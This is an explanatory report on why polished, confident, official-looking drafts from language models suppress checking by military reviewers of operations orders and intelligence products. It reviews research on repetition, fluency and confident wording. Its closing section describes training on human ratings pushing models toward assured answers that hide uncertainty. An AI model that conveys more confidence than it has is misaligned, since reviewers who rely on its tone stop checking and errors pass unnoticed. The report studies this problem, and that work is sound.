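# Fluency, confident tone and official formatting as cues that suppress checking

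## The reviewer's problem and the terms needed to judge it

Apart from its evidence, how easily a document reads, how sure it sounds and how official it looks can all affect whether its claims seem true. Psychologists have studied such effects for decades. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now produce readable, confident and official-looking text at almost no cost. Armed forces use them to draft documents with a fixed format, including orders that send units into an operation and reports that inform commanders about an adversary.

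A model draft is a document that a language model wrote, wholly or in part, and that nobody has yet validated. The reviewer who must approve it, usually a staff officer or a supervising analyst, receives a well-written document with every heading in place but does not have time to verify every line, and so has to decide what to check. Checking means comparing a claim with something outside the draft, such as its source, a map or a calculation. Even careful rereading does not count, because it will not reveal a crossing time that is wrong but consistent throughout an order.

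Three captains on the staff of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade described working with such drafts in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. In the twelfth hour of planning during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the lead plans officer spent twenty minutes at a map talking through a defensive operation while a tool transcribed him. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order, in the correct format. The staff finished each of its three orders in about 23 hours, so a draft that appears near hour thirteen leaves roughly ten hours for correction, approval and other staff work.

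The staff found several kinds of error in the drafts: wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map by which units coordinate their movement), plausible-sounding names of control measures that were not in the original order, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. The captains call this pattern "hidden confidence", since the wrong passages were as polished as the right ones and carried no warning. Section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat the output as validated. The article gives no count of errors and no comparison with orders that people wrote by hand, and its list can only include mistakes that somebody noticed. It is therefore good evidence of the kinds of error to expect, but not of how often they occur or go unnoticed.

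### How widely US forces use these tools

The main channel is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, which opened in December 2025. James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, said on September 22, 2026, that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He said roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the start of the current administration.

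The total is consistent with the figure of more than 1.6 million published in June by the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports a claim by Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, that up to 2 million people use the platform each week. That claim conflicts with the total, because weekly users cannot outnumber the people who have ever used the platform. Mazol's count is the safer of the two.

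These counts don't show how many of the people draft orders or intelligence reports, but the intended uses include staff documents. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, it described ChatGPT's role as supporting document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Mazol said the models will also go onto the secret and top-secret networks.

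AI can make drafting much faster. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that a tool for spot reports (short accounts of an event as it unfolds) cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. But calling the people on the scene to confirm such a report still takes a reviewer as long as before.

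### What an operations order and an intelligence product contain

An operations order is the standard five-paragraph military document that directs units to carry out an operation. Each "paragraph" is a chapter with numbered parts, and a brigade's order usually adds annexes, map overlays and tables. The U.S. Army's manual on the subject is *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). Headings vary a little between services and periods. The fourth paragraph, now "sustainment", is called "service support" in an older Army lesson script in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The fifth is called "command and control" or "command and signal".

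| Paragraph | What it contains | An example of a check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situation | Enemy and friendly forces, terrain, units that join or leave the command | Compare a unit's designation with the higher headquarters' order |
| Mission | A short statement of who does what, when, where and why | Compare the task and purpose with those the higher headquarters assigned |
| Execution | The commander's intent, the concept of the operation, tasks for each unit, timings | Measure a route on the map and recalculate the travel time |
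| Sustainment | Supply, transport, maintenance, medical support | Recalculate the fuel requirement from distance and vehicle numbers |
| Command and signal | Location of commanders, succession of command, radio arrangements | Compare a frequency with the unit's signal instructions |

According to a training page of the Civil Air Patrol, the US Air Force's civilian auxiliary, "Orders contain facts. Plans contain assumptions." The same rule appears in the Army lesson script, where planners list assumptions in a plan and leave them out of an order. Because an order has no regular place for a guess, any guess a model supplies when drafting one will be worded like a fact.

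An intelligence product is a standard-form report that gives decision-makers an assessment based on collected information. The form varies by agency and purpose, but most products open with a classification marking, the issuing organisation, a date and often a serial number. The title and main judgments come next, so that a hurried reader gets the conclusion before the reasoning. The body sets out the information and reasoning, usually with some description of the information's source and reliability. Longer products also state gaps in the evidence and alternative explanations.

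Intelligence products use estimative language throughout, a fixed vocabulary for stating likelihood and confidence. In Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for analytic writing, "likely" means a probability between 55 and 80 percent, while "high confidence" refers to the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. A writer can type either phrase without having weighed anything, and can fill in the rest of the format just as easily. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, drawing on CNN's reporting, describes a false assessment of a Chinese ship's cargo that circulated in the standard format after an analyst had used AI to format it.

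### How a model fills in a form

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model receives existing text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After a vast number of these adjustments, developers usually train the model further on sample answers and people's ratings of its output, which favours clear, well-organised prose. To write something new, the model calculates probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the text written so far. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

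A standard document suits this procedure very well. "Mission" follows "Situation" in every five-paragraph order, and certain phrases recur under each heading, so the next token is easy to predict. Examples are also public. The U.S. Air Force's *Five Paragraph Order Training Tool Guide* prints the form with text from a declassified order of the multinational corps in Iraq. It is unknown whether that guide was in any model's training data, but similar material is plentiful, and a user can also paste a template into the prompt.

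A model can write a complete sentence in the correct form without having the right facts to put in it. Suppose a sentence begins "2nd Battalion crosses Phase Line". The orders a model has processed make it probable that a short code name comes next, but they don't determine which line this battalion crosses tonight. If the name is in the transcript or in an order that the user supplied, the model will often reproduce it correctly. If the name is missing, or the model confuses it with another, the model still completes the sentence with some code name. Similarly, a travel time such as "90 minutes" fits the sentence whether or not it was calculated from the distance and speed. Some tools look up documents or run calculations before they write, which helps, but a reader can't tell from the finished sentence whether this was done.

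A human staff puts an order into its official format after doing the planning. The Air Force guide's stated purpose is to help create an order once a planning process is complete. At Fort Polk the staff had done that planning, and the captains stress that the tool formalised a concept the officers had already worked out and spoken aloud. The same tool could produce the same headings from a two-line prompt. A reviewer who sees only the finished draft cannot be sure whether any planning came before it.

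A fabrication, commonly called a "hallucination", is content that a model has invented and presented as fact, without any intent to deceive. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, recalls the standard example in Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026). In 2023 a judge sanctioned two New York lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The control measures at Fort Polk that existed in no order were also fabrications. The inverted phase lines were a different kind of error, since the lines themselves presumably existed. A reviewer who searches the higher headquarters' order for an invented name will find nothing, which exposes the fabrication. The same search will find both inverted phase lines and seem to confirm them, so the reviewer needs the map to see that they are the wrong way round.

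In *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT*, written for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, Pharathikoune (2025) advises that a subject matter expert should always validate the responses of the Army's models, because the models rely on patterns in their training data and lack human judgment. This is sound advice, but it doesn't help an expert who has an hour to review several hundred claims decide which ones to check. The look of the draft can influence that decision.

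### The cues and the words for them

A cue is a feature of a text, other than its evidence, that a reader takes as a sign that the text is true. This is often reasonable. A captain who hands in a clear and complete order has usually done the planning, and a standard layout lets a reviewer find each item where it should be. When a model writes the draft, a polished look is much weaker evidence that the work was done.

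Ease of reading is the cue with the longest research record. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy a text feels to read and understand. Simple words, legible type and repetition all increase it. Repetition leads to the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. A reviewer who sees the same crossing time in the execution paragraph, in an annex and on a briefing slide may find it familiar by the third time, even though nobody has checked it against the map.

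Confident wording works through the confidence heuristic, the shortcut of treating a speaker's expressed certainty as a sign of knowledge. The shortcut's reliability depends on calibration, the match between stated or perceived confidence and how often the claims are right. If a writer marks a hundred claims "90 percent sure" and about ninety are correct, the writer is well calibrated and the reader can safely rely on the phrase. A flat declarative sentence also conveys confidence, even without a number, and a model can produce one whether the unit designation in it is right or wrong.

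Official formatting affects source credibility, which is how expert and trustworthy the apparent source of a message seems to its reader. A classification marking and a serial number suggest that a document comes from an institution with procedures and people who answer for its contents, so a reader may trust sentences that no one in the institution has examined.

Believing a draft more is not always harmful, since much of a draft is correct. Discernment is the quantity to watch. It is the average truth rating readers give to true claims minus the average they give to false ones. Suppose true claims average 70 out of 100 and false claims 50, so discernment is 20. If better prose raises both averages by ten points, discernment stays at 20, but a reviewer who accepts any claim rated above 55 will now accept the average false claim.

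### Believing a claim and deciding not to check it

Belief and checking are separate outcomes, connected by a simple calculation. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a claim is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes out wrong, and *c* the effort of a check that would reliably catch the error. The check is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. If a check takes five minutes and an uncaught error would cause a hundred minutes of rework, the reviewer should check any claim with more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong. A smooth paragraph that lowers the estimate from 10 percent to 4 percent therefore eliminates the check, but a drop from 30 percent to 24 percent doesn't change the reviewer's decision.

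In an operations order, the loss can be far greater than rework. The captains at Fort Polk name fratricide and missed linkups between units. With such losses, almost every claim is worth checking and time becomes the limit, so it makes sense to rank the claims by *p* × *L* / *c* and work down the list. An hour allows twelve five-minute checks, so a cue that moves a claim from tenth place to fifteenth leaves it unchecked, even if the reviewer still has real doubts about it.

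Reviewers rarely calculate like this, and a cue may suppress checking without changing any estimate. An official format can suggest that someone earlier in the chain has already done the checking, and a fluent sentence may not prompt any questions. Conversely, a reviewer who is fully convinced may still check because the job requires it. The captains recommend naming a validator for each class of product, which makes checking a duty even when no one suspects an error.

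Most of the research measures belief. Participants typically read statements or short messages and rate how true, accurate or trustworthy they seem, often without being able to look anything up and with no penalty for being wrong. These ratings show whether and how much a cue changes *p*. But they can't establish whether an officer who has a map and must sign off would skip the check, since that depends on the loss, the time available, and whether the officer was going to check that line in the first place.

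## Judging how much easy reading raises belief

How much easy reading raises belief depends on what makes the text easy to read. Seeing a claim a second time has a small, dependable effect, measured in nearly two hundred studies. Clear type and simple wording have weaker effects that don't always replicate. The best estimates therefore come from repetition. A reviewer reading a model's draft is more likely to notice its wording, so these estimates should be applied to such drafts with caution.

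### How ease turns into a judgment of truth

Suppose a draft order states that a bridge can carry sixty tons. Clear print, familiar words and repetition help a reviewer read and understand the sentence faster. The reviewer usually notices this ease only as a sense that the sentence sounds right, but that sense makes them more likely to judge the figure true.

People can go wrong when they infer from a feeling of ease that a claim is true. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what caused them. Some causes of ease do bear on truth, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But repetition or better colour contrast can produce a similar feeling without making the claim any more likely to be true. A referee whose comments appear in the *Peer Review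 File* of a 2026 meta-analysis objected to treating the inference as always mistaken. The referee wrote that ease goes along with coherence, social consensus and agreement with what one already knows, and that the problem is that people don't notice when it comes from something else, such as the font.

Readers who notice that a claim has been repeated may correct for the effect on their belief. *The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) points out that when repetition is conspicuous, people may correctly attribute the ease of reading to it. For example, a reviewer who remembers seeing the same crossing time on a slide ten minutes ago has an obvious explanation for why it feels familiar. The paper adds that recognising a claim could instead make it more believable, because the reader thinks "I've read that somewhere".

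This is the leading account, but it isn't settled. Repetition also makes a statement more familiar and may strengthen the links between its parts in memory. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, caution that the model parameter usually labeled "fluency" could reflect any of these processes. The practical result for a repeated claim is the same whichever process is at work, but the distinction matters a lot for a claim that is merely well written. If repetition raises belief mainly through familiarity, experiments on repetition reveal little about the effect of smooth prose.

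### What repetition does

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino published the first demonstration in 1977. On three occasions, two weeks apart, they gave college students a list of sixty plausible statements, some true and some false. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other forty were new each time. One of the false statements was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", reprinted in *That's just like, your opinion, man*. The students rated each statement's validity from 1 to 7. Their average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed roughly level. The rise occurred for false statements as well as true ones.

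Most of the gain in that experiment came with the second reading. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, extended the test to as many as 27 repetitions and found that perceived truth kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts. For a reviewer, the first duplicate in a draft therefore matters most. Long runs of repetition do occur in intelligence reporting, as in the briefs on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

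To combine studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two average ratings by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average. They call the result *d*, or *g* when it includes a small correction for sample size. Dechêne and colleagues produced the first meta-analysis in 2010, from 51 studies. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) report its two estimates in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*. The effect was 0.39 when comparing a statement's rating at second reading with its rating at first, and 0.50 when comparing repeated statements with new ones in the same test.

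Both estimates rest on some guesswork. Twenty-three of the 51 studies gave no standard deviations, so Dechêne and colleagues used an average from the studies that did. If the better-reported studies also measured more precisely, that average would be too small for the rest and would inflate the result. Henderson and colleagues had planned to update the meta-analysis, but after a pilot they concluded that the older papers didn't contain enough information to do it properly, so they catalogued the literature instead.

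In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) nevertheless attempted a new estimate from a much larger base of 182 studies, 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants. Their estimate is 0.37 after correcting for "small-study effects", the tendency of small studies to report larger effects than big ones, partly because small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. The correction method, PEESE, fits a line relating each study's result to its imprecision and takes the value the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. They added the correction after their first submission, when a statistical referee pressed them to.

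| Estimate | Comparison | Effect size | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dechêne and colleagues, 2010 | Same statement, first and second rating | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Dechêne and colleagues, 2010 | Repeated and new statements | 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Ye and colleagues, 2026, apparently before correction | Repeated and new statements | 0.57 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Ye and colleagues, 2026, after correction | Repeated and new statements | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.44 |

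The corrected figure is the best one to plan with. The 0.57 comes from the supplement, where Ye and colleagues show that it ranges from 0.46 to 0.65 depending on how they fill in missing statistics, so poor reporting is still a problem.

An effect of 0.37 is easy to overlook in a single judgment. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will exceed a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect. On a scale of 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, repetition adds about seven points. In the earlier example of a reviewer who accepts anything rated above 55, that would raise the average false claim from 50 to 57, and the reviewer would accept it.

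The effect also varies widely between experimental conditions. The variances in the supplement imply that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.5 across conditions, which is larger than the corrected average. Some conditions must therefore produce a strong effect and others none, or even a reversal. Signals about whether a statement is true account for part of this variation. Without such a signal, the corrected effect is 0.43. When the statement came with a qualifier suggesting it was false, such as "it is unlikely that", the estimate was 0.01. When participants learned which statements were false after first reading them, repetition made them rate those statements as much less true, with an effect of −0.90. Simple "false" labels did not reliably reduce the effect. These comparisons rest on five to ten effect sizes each, and Ye and colleagues advise caution in using them.

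### What legibility and wording do

Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz reported in 1999 that legibility alone could have a similar effect. They showed people simple factual statements, half in colours that stood out from the background and half in colours that were harder to read. Nobody saw any statement twice. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones more often. Whether a statement was true made no difference.

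Later experiments have not supported this result consistently. Schmidt and Heck describe the evidence on visual contrast as mixed and the effect of repetition as very robust. The referee quoted in the *Peer Review File* agrees that colour contrast has had a smaller effect but warns against concluding that visual ease matters less in general. Nobody has matched colour contrast and repetition so that they make reading feel equally easy, and a barely noticeable change of colour may simply add less ease than reading a sentence twice.

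The evidence is even weaker for wording, which is closer to what a language model changes. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people judged concretely worded trivia statements truer than abstract ones. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated the experiment in 2019 with larger samples and a preregistered plan. They found differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation, well below the original and too small to distinguish from zero.

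The 0.37 figure estimates the effect of meeting a claim again, so it doesn't apply to polished prose in general. It applies to a model's draft only where the draft repeats itself or something the reviewer has already seen. The effect of smooth wording alone is probably smaller, at least for single sentences. None of these experiments used a whole document, where a reader might form an impression of the writer's care over several pages and let it affect how they judge every claim. The weak results on contrast are also a reason to doubt that hard-to-read type is a remedy.

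### What prior knowledge protects against

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh found that repetition raised belief even in false statements that contradicted what participants had shown they knew. They called this "knowledge neglect". Researchers had long assumed that repetition sways people only when they don't know the answer.

Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment to work out how this happens. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* reports that 39 people judged 176 statements, of which half were true, half were likely to be common knowledge and half were repeated. "The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" was both true and likely to be known. Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of how participants judge a statement. Both use three probabilities: *K*, that the participant retrieves the relevant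 knowledge; *F*, that the participant goes by how the statement feels and accepts it, which repetition makes more likely; and *G*, that a participant with nothing else to go on guesses "true".

In the knowledge-first model, readers search their memory and go by the feeling only if the search fails. They accept a false claim with probability (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]. In the feeling-first model, readers who go by the feeling never search their memory, so the probability is *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*. The order has a large effect on the results. The table below uses invented values, with *K* at 0.7, *G* at 0.5, and *F* rising from 0.1 for new claims to 0.3 for repeated ones.

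| Model | Claim | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge first | New | 86.5% | 16.5% | 70 points |
| Knowledge first | Repeated | 89.5% | 19.5% | 70 points |
| Feeling first | New | 86.5% | 23.5% | 63 points |
| Feeling first | Repeated | 89.5% | 40.5% | 49 points |

The last column shows discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, measured here by acceptances rather than ratings. If readers consult their knowledge before the feeling of ease, repetition makes them slightly more likely to accept any claim, and discernment stays the same. If the feeling comes first, repetition reduces discernment, and experts lose part of their advantage.

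Fazio and colleagues found that the feeling-first model fitted their data and the knowledge-first model did not. Recent work makes that conclusion less secure. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports that the two models fitted existing data about equally well when re-analysed. Two new experiments with 324 participants, designed to distinguish the models, favoured the knowledge-first model. Schmidt and Heck varied the share of true statements in three experiments and found that repetition seemed to reduce discernment, a result that leans towards the feeling-first model. But they could not rule out the knowledge-first model once they allowed for people knowing more about true statements than about false ones, or the reverse.

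Even experts are not immune, but there is dispute about why knowledge fails to protect them fully and how badly it fails. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the effect in readers who had both knowledge and a firm opinion to protect them.

Much of this dispute may not matter to someone reviewing an order. The two models disagree about how well knowledge holds up against a fluent false figure, such as when an experienced logistics officer who knows roughly how much fuel a tank company burns in a day reads a wrong amount. But nobody knows from experience which code name belongs to tonight's phase line, or which battalion crosses it first. For such details *K* is close to zero unless the reviewer has studied the higher headquarters' order, so the two formulas give nearly the same answer, and an expert reviewer is in much the same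 position as a student judging unfamiliar trivia.

### Judging accuracy at the first reading

What readers do when they first see a claim strongly affects how much repetition raises their belief in it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, demonstrated this in two online experiments with statements about invented products. In the first, 527 participants read sixty statements, each for at least five seconds, then did arithmetic for about a minute. They then rated the truth of those sixty statements and sixty new ones, and judged the repeated statements clearly truer.

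The second experiment, with 519 different participants, differed only in having them rate how true each statement was as they first read it. In the later test, they rated repeated and new statements as about equally true. The sample was large enough that Bell and colleagues would very probably have detected even a small difference. They did not randomly assign people to read or to judge, because these were separate experiments, but both samples came from the same panel and the result agrees with several earlier studies.

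A likely explanation is that people who judge a statement remember their verdict and can recall it when they see the statement again, instead of relying on how familiar it feels. The experiments provide some evidence for this. Participants saw statements labelled as either advertising or the results of scientific studies. In the later test, those who had only read the statements rated the two kinds about equally, while those who had judged them rated the advertising slightly lower, as if they had retained some of their initial doubt.

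The protection may not last. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the effect came back after a week, presumably because participants had forgotten their verdicts. It is also unclear how much the protection depends on knowing the subject. *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true* (Warren, 2019) describes research in which people who behaved like fact-checkers protected themselves by drawing on their own knowledge. But the effect also disappeared in Bell and colleagues' study, where participants could not have known anything about the brands beforehand because they were invented.

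A staff officer who first reads a model's order for layout, or to turn it into slides, is in much the same position as the participants who only read the statements. By the time that officer reviews the order for accuracy, its claims are familiar. An officer who asks "is this right?" on the first pass avoids that particular disadvantage, but judging that a claim looks right is not the same as checking it. The participants who judged every statement had nothing to compare it with. Their ratings showed no repetition effect but were not necessarily more accurate.

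### Readers with the source in front of them

A reviewer often has a source to compare the draft with, such as the transcript or the higher headquarters' order. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, tested how well people notice what a readable AI version leaves out when they can see the original. They told 306 English speakers that a tool had translated a text into Chinese and back again, but they had prepared the results themselves. One version was a paraphrase that ChatGPT had written to be easy to read. In the other, a researcher had restored content that the paraphrase had simplified or dropped. Participants saw the original beside one of the versions and rated the translation's overall quality from 1 to 7.

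Participants never rated the easy version higher than the faithful one, which suggests that they weren't rating readability in place of faithfulness. With simple stories, they gave the faithful version 5.85 and the easy version 5.27, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. With difficult passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the two ratings were nearly the same, at 5.23 and 5.21.

The difficult passages produced the worrying result. Participants valued the faithful and easy versions equally, even though, by one measure of shared vocabulary, the faithful version had a 45 percent overlap with the original and the easy version only 14 percent. Perhaps the readers couldn't follow Marcus Aurelius well enough to see what was missing, or they may have noticed some of the loss and forgiven it because the easy version was so much easier to read. A single rating of overall quality can't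 separate these explanations.

The comparison between versions is also limited because Mao and colleagues collected ratings for the two versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, instead of assigning people to a version at random. Attitudes to AI changed over that time, and each level of difficulty involved only two texts. The study is therefore modest evidence that people notice lost content when the source is simple and can miss it when the source is hard. A long order from a higher headquarters, full of abbreviations and cross-references, is a hard source for anyone who didn't write it.

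### When polish is good evidence, and when it stops being so

Easy reading can mislead people, but Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that it is usually reasonable to rely on it. A statement can feel easy to read because the reader has met it before. If most of the statements people meet are true, then statements that feel familiar are more likely to be true than those that don't. Bell and colleagues find this premise plausible, since people tend to surround themselves with trustworthy company and seek out reliable news.

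The argument uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds that a claim is true after one notices a cue are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio, which is how often true claims show the cue divided by how often false claims do. If true claims feel easy more often than false ones, the ratio is above 1 and the feeling is evidence that a claim is true. The ratio is 1 when both feel easy equally often, and the feeling then carries no information, however strong it is.

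The same reasoning works for whole documents. Suppose human staff officers write 100 drafts, of which 80 are sound, meaning that they contain no error serious enough to send them back. If 90 percent of the sound drafts are polished but only 30 percent of the unsound ones are, then 72 sound drafts and 6 unsound ones are polished. A reviewer who sees polish can raise the estimated chance that a draft is sound from 80 to 92 percent. Roughness should change the estimate more, lowering it to 36 percent, because only 8 of the 22 rough drafts are sound.

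Suppose a model writes the drafts instead and polishes 95 percent of them, whether or not they are sound. Of 100 drafts, 76 sound and 19 unsound ones are polished, so a polished draft has an 80 percent chance of being sound, the same as before the reviewer looked. The model's drafts are no worse than the human ones, but roughness no longer warns the reviewer about most of the unsound ones, since only 1 in 20 looks rough, compared with 14 in 20 for the human drafts. If half the drafts come from officers and half from the model, and the reviewer can't tell which are which, polish raises the chance that a draft is sound only to about 86 percent.

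A reviewer who keeps applying the old rule will estimate an 8 percent risk that a polished draft is unsound, when the true risk is 20 percent. Suppose a full check takes an hour, and an unsound draft would need eight hours of rework if it went out. By the reviewer's estimate, the check would save less than 40 minutes of rework on average and so seem not worth doing. It is worth doing, because the average saving at the true risk is 96 minutes.

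Economists call an indicator like polish a costly signal. It is informative because it takes effort to produce, and people who are good at the underlying job find that effort easier or more worthwhile. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert examined what happens when that effort is no longer needed, using job applications on the platform Freelancer.com. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications were closely tailored to the job, but only before language models became available. Galdin and Silbert also used a model of the market to simulate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often than before, and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

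The findings support the example's main point, that a cue can become worthless when writing well takes little effort, even if nobody writes worse. They don't confirm its numbers, because tailoring an application to a job is different from writing smooth prose, and the hiring figures come from a simulation, not counts of actual hires. The cases also differ because a reviewer can open the map, whereas an employer who can no longer rely on the letter still has to choose someone.

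The employers do seem to have adjusted to the change, but laboratory evidence suggests that reviewers may not. Bell and colleagues tested for such an adjustment by labelling 20 percent of the statements in the first phase as advertising for some participants and 60 percent for others. The group that saw more advertising had good reason to trust familiar claims less, but the repetition effect was the same in both groups.

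Feedback may explain the difference. Employers on Freelancer.com were spending their own money and could see how each job turned out, while the participants never learned which statements were true. A staff officer who reviews model drafts gets partial feedback, through corrections when someone catches an error, but may never learn about errors that everyone misses.

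## Judging how much confident wording raises belief

When readers can't find out how often a source is right, confident wording can raise belief at least as much as repetition does. Once they can, its advantage over hesitant wording mostly disappears, and they may end up trusting a confident source that makes mistakes less than a hesitant one. Few reviewers have a record of a model's past errors, so most should expect the larger effect.

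### When a confident tone deserves trust

The confidence heuristic works if speakers know roughly how much they know and face consequences for sounding sure when they are wrong. On a staff, both conditions usually hold. An engineer officer knows whether she has inspected a bridge or is guessing from a photograph, and if she announces the wrong load limit, she will have to explain it. In several older laboratory studies, advisers expressed the confidence they felt, and their confidence tended to correlate with their accuracy. Sah, Moore and MacCoun point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013) that participants in those studies may have been rational to follow the confident adviser.

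In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) report three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one, partly because they thought that adviser knew more.

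In a hypothetical example, two advisers recommend the same ten stocks, and seven rise. One had given each stock a 70 percent chance of rising, which matched the result. The other had said 95 percent, which was far too high. A client who only counts successful picks will credit each adviser with seven, and may remember the more confident one as more knowledgeable.

Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. An experienced analyst may therefore distrust a forecast that admits no doubt, but might not distrust an operations order, where readers expect every line to be definite.

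### When a confident source turns out to be wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, had people judge two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one not. According to a summary from the British Psychological Society, people found the confident witness more credible at first. They then learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, which meant the confident witness had also misjudged how well they knew it. After that, people found the unconfident witness more credible.

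In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence signals accuracy until they get evidence of how well the two match. Using that evidence takes effort. In the experiments in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults used it less well when they had to do a second task at the same time. A reviewer who catches a wrong unit designation in a draft should trust its other unhedged claims less, but may not do so while also answering the phone.

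Sah and colleagues suspected that people rely on an adviser's confidence when the adviser's accuracy is hard to find out. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of five strangers from photographs. After each first estimate, participants saw a fictional adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The adviser was either about 95 percent or about 30 percent confident, and was either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. One group learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, a second group never learned, and a third could pay to find out.

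Sah and colleagues measured persuasion as the distance a participant moved towards the advice, divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, is advised 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of a possible 20 pounds, for a score of 0.75.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Persuasion by confident adviser | Persuasion by unconfident adviser |
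| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available at a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not statistically significant) |

When participants had no information about accuracy, the effect of confidence was roughly half a standard deviation, calculated from the reported test statistics, compared with a corrected estimate of 0.37 for repetition. The comparison is loose because few drafts differ in tone as much as "95 percent" differs from "30 percent". When information about accuracy was free, accuracy became the main influence on persuasion, and participants rated the adviser who was confident and wrong as the least credible.

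The group that could pay for information provides rare evidence about checking as well as belief. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53 percent bought information at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one. Out of a possible five purchases, people with an unconfident adviser made 1.58 on average and people with a confident one made 0.63, which is 60 percent fewer. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often people paid, so they checked a confident adviser no more often when that adviser was wrong every time.

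A staff officer probably has more reason to check than the participants did. Participants received the information after their final estimate, so it could only help with the next photograph, whereas an officer who looks at a map can correct the claim in question. Participants also had to give up one lottery ticket for the information, half of what a perfect estimate earned. The experiment is good evidence that confidence discourages checking, but the 60 percent figure shouldn't be applied to a headquarters.

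### Why a model's tone is a weak guide to its knowledge

The heuristic depends on speakers facing consequences for wrong answers and knowing how much they know. A model faces no consequences, but it meets the second condition to some extent. When it answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and answers with higher probabilities are more often right. The user normally sees only the words, though, and "The answer is C because" is a natural way to begin an explanation whether the model gave option C a probability of 46 percent or 96 percent. According to UC Irvine (2025), chatbots did not at that time automatically include wording that showed how confident they were.

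Training a model on people's ratings can widen the gap between how confident it sounds and how much it knows. If raters prefer assured answers, the model will learn to produce more of them. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined such ratings and found a bias against answers that expressed uncertainty.

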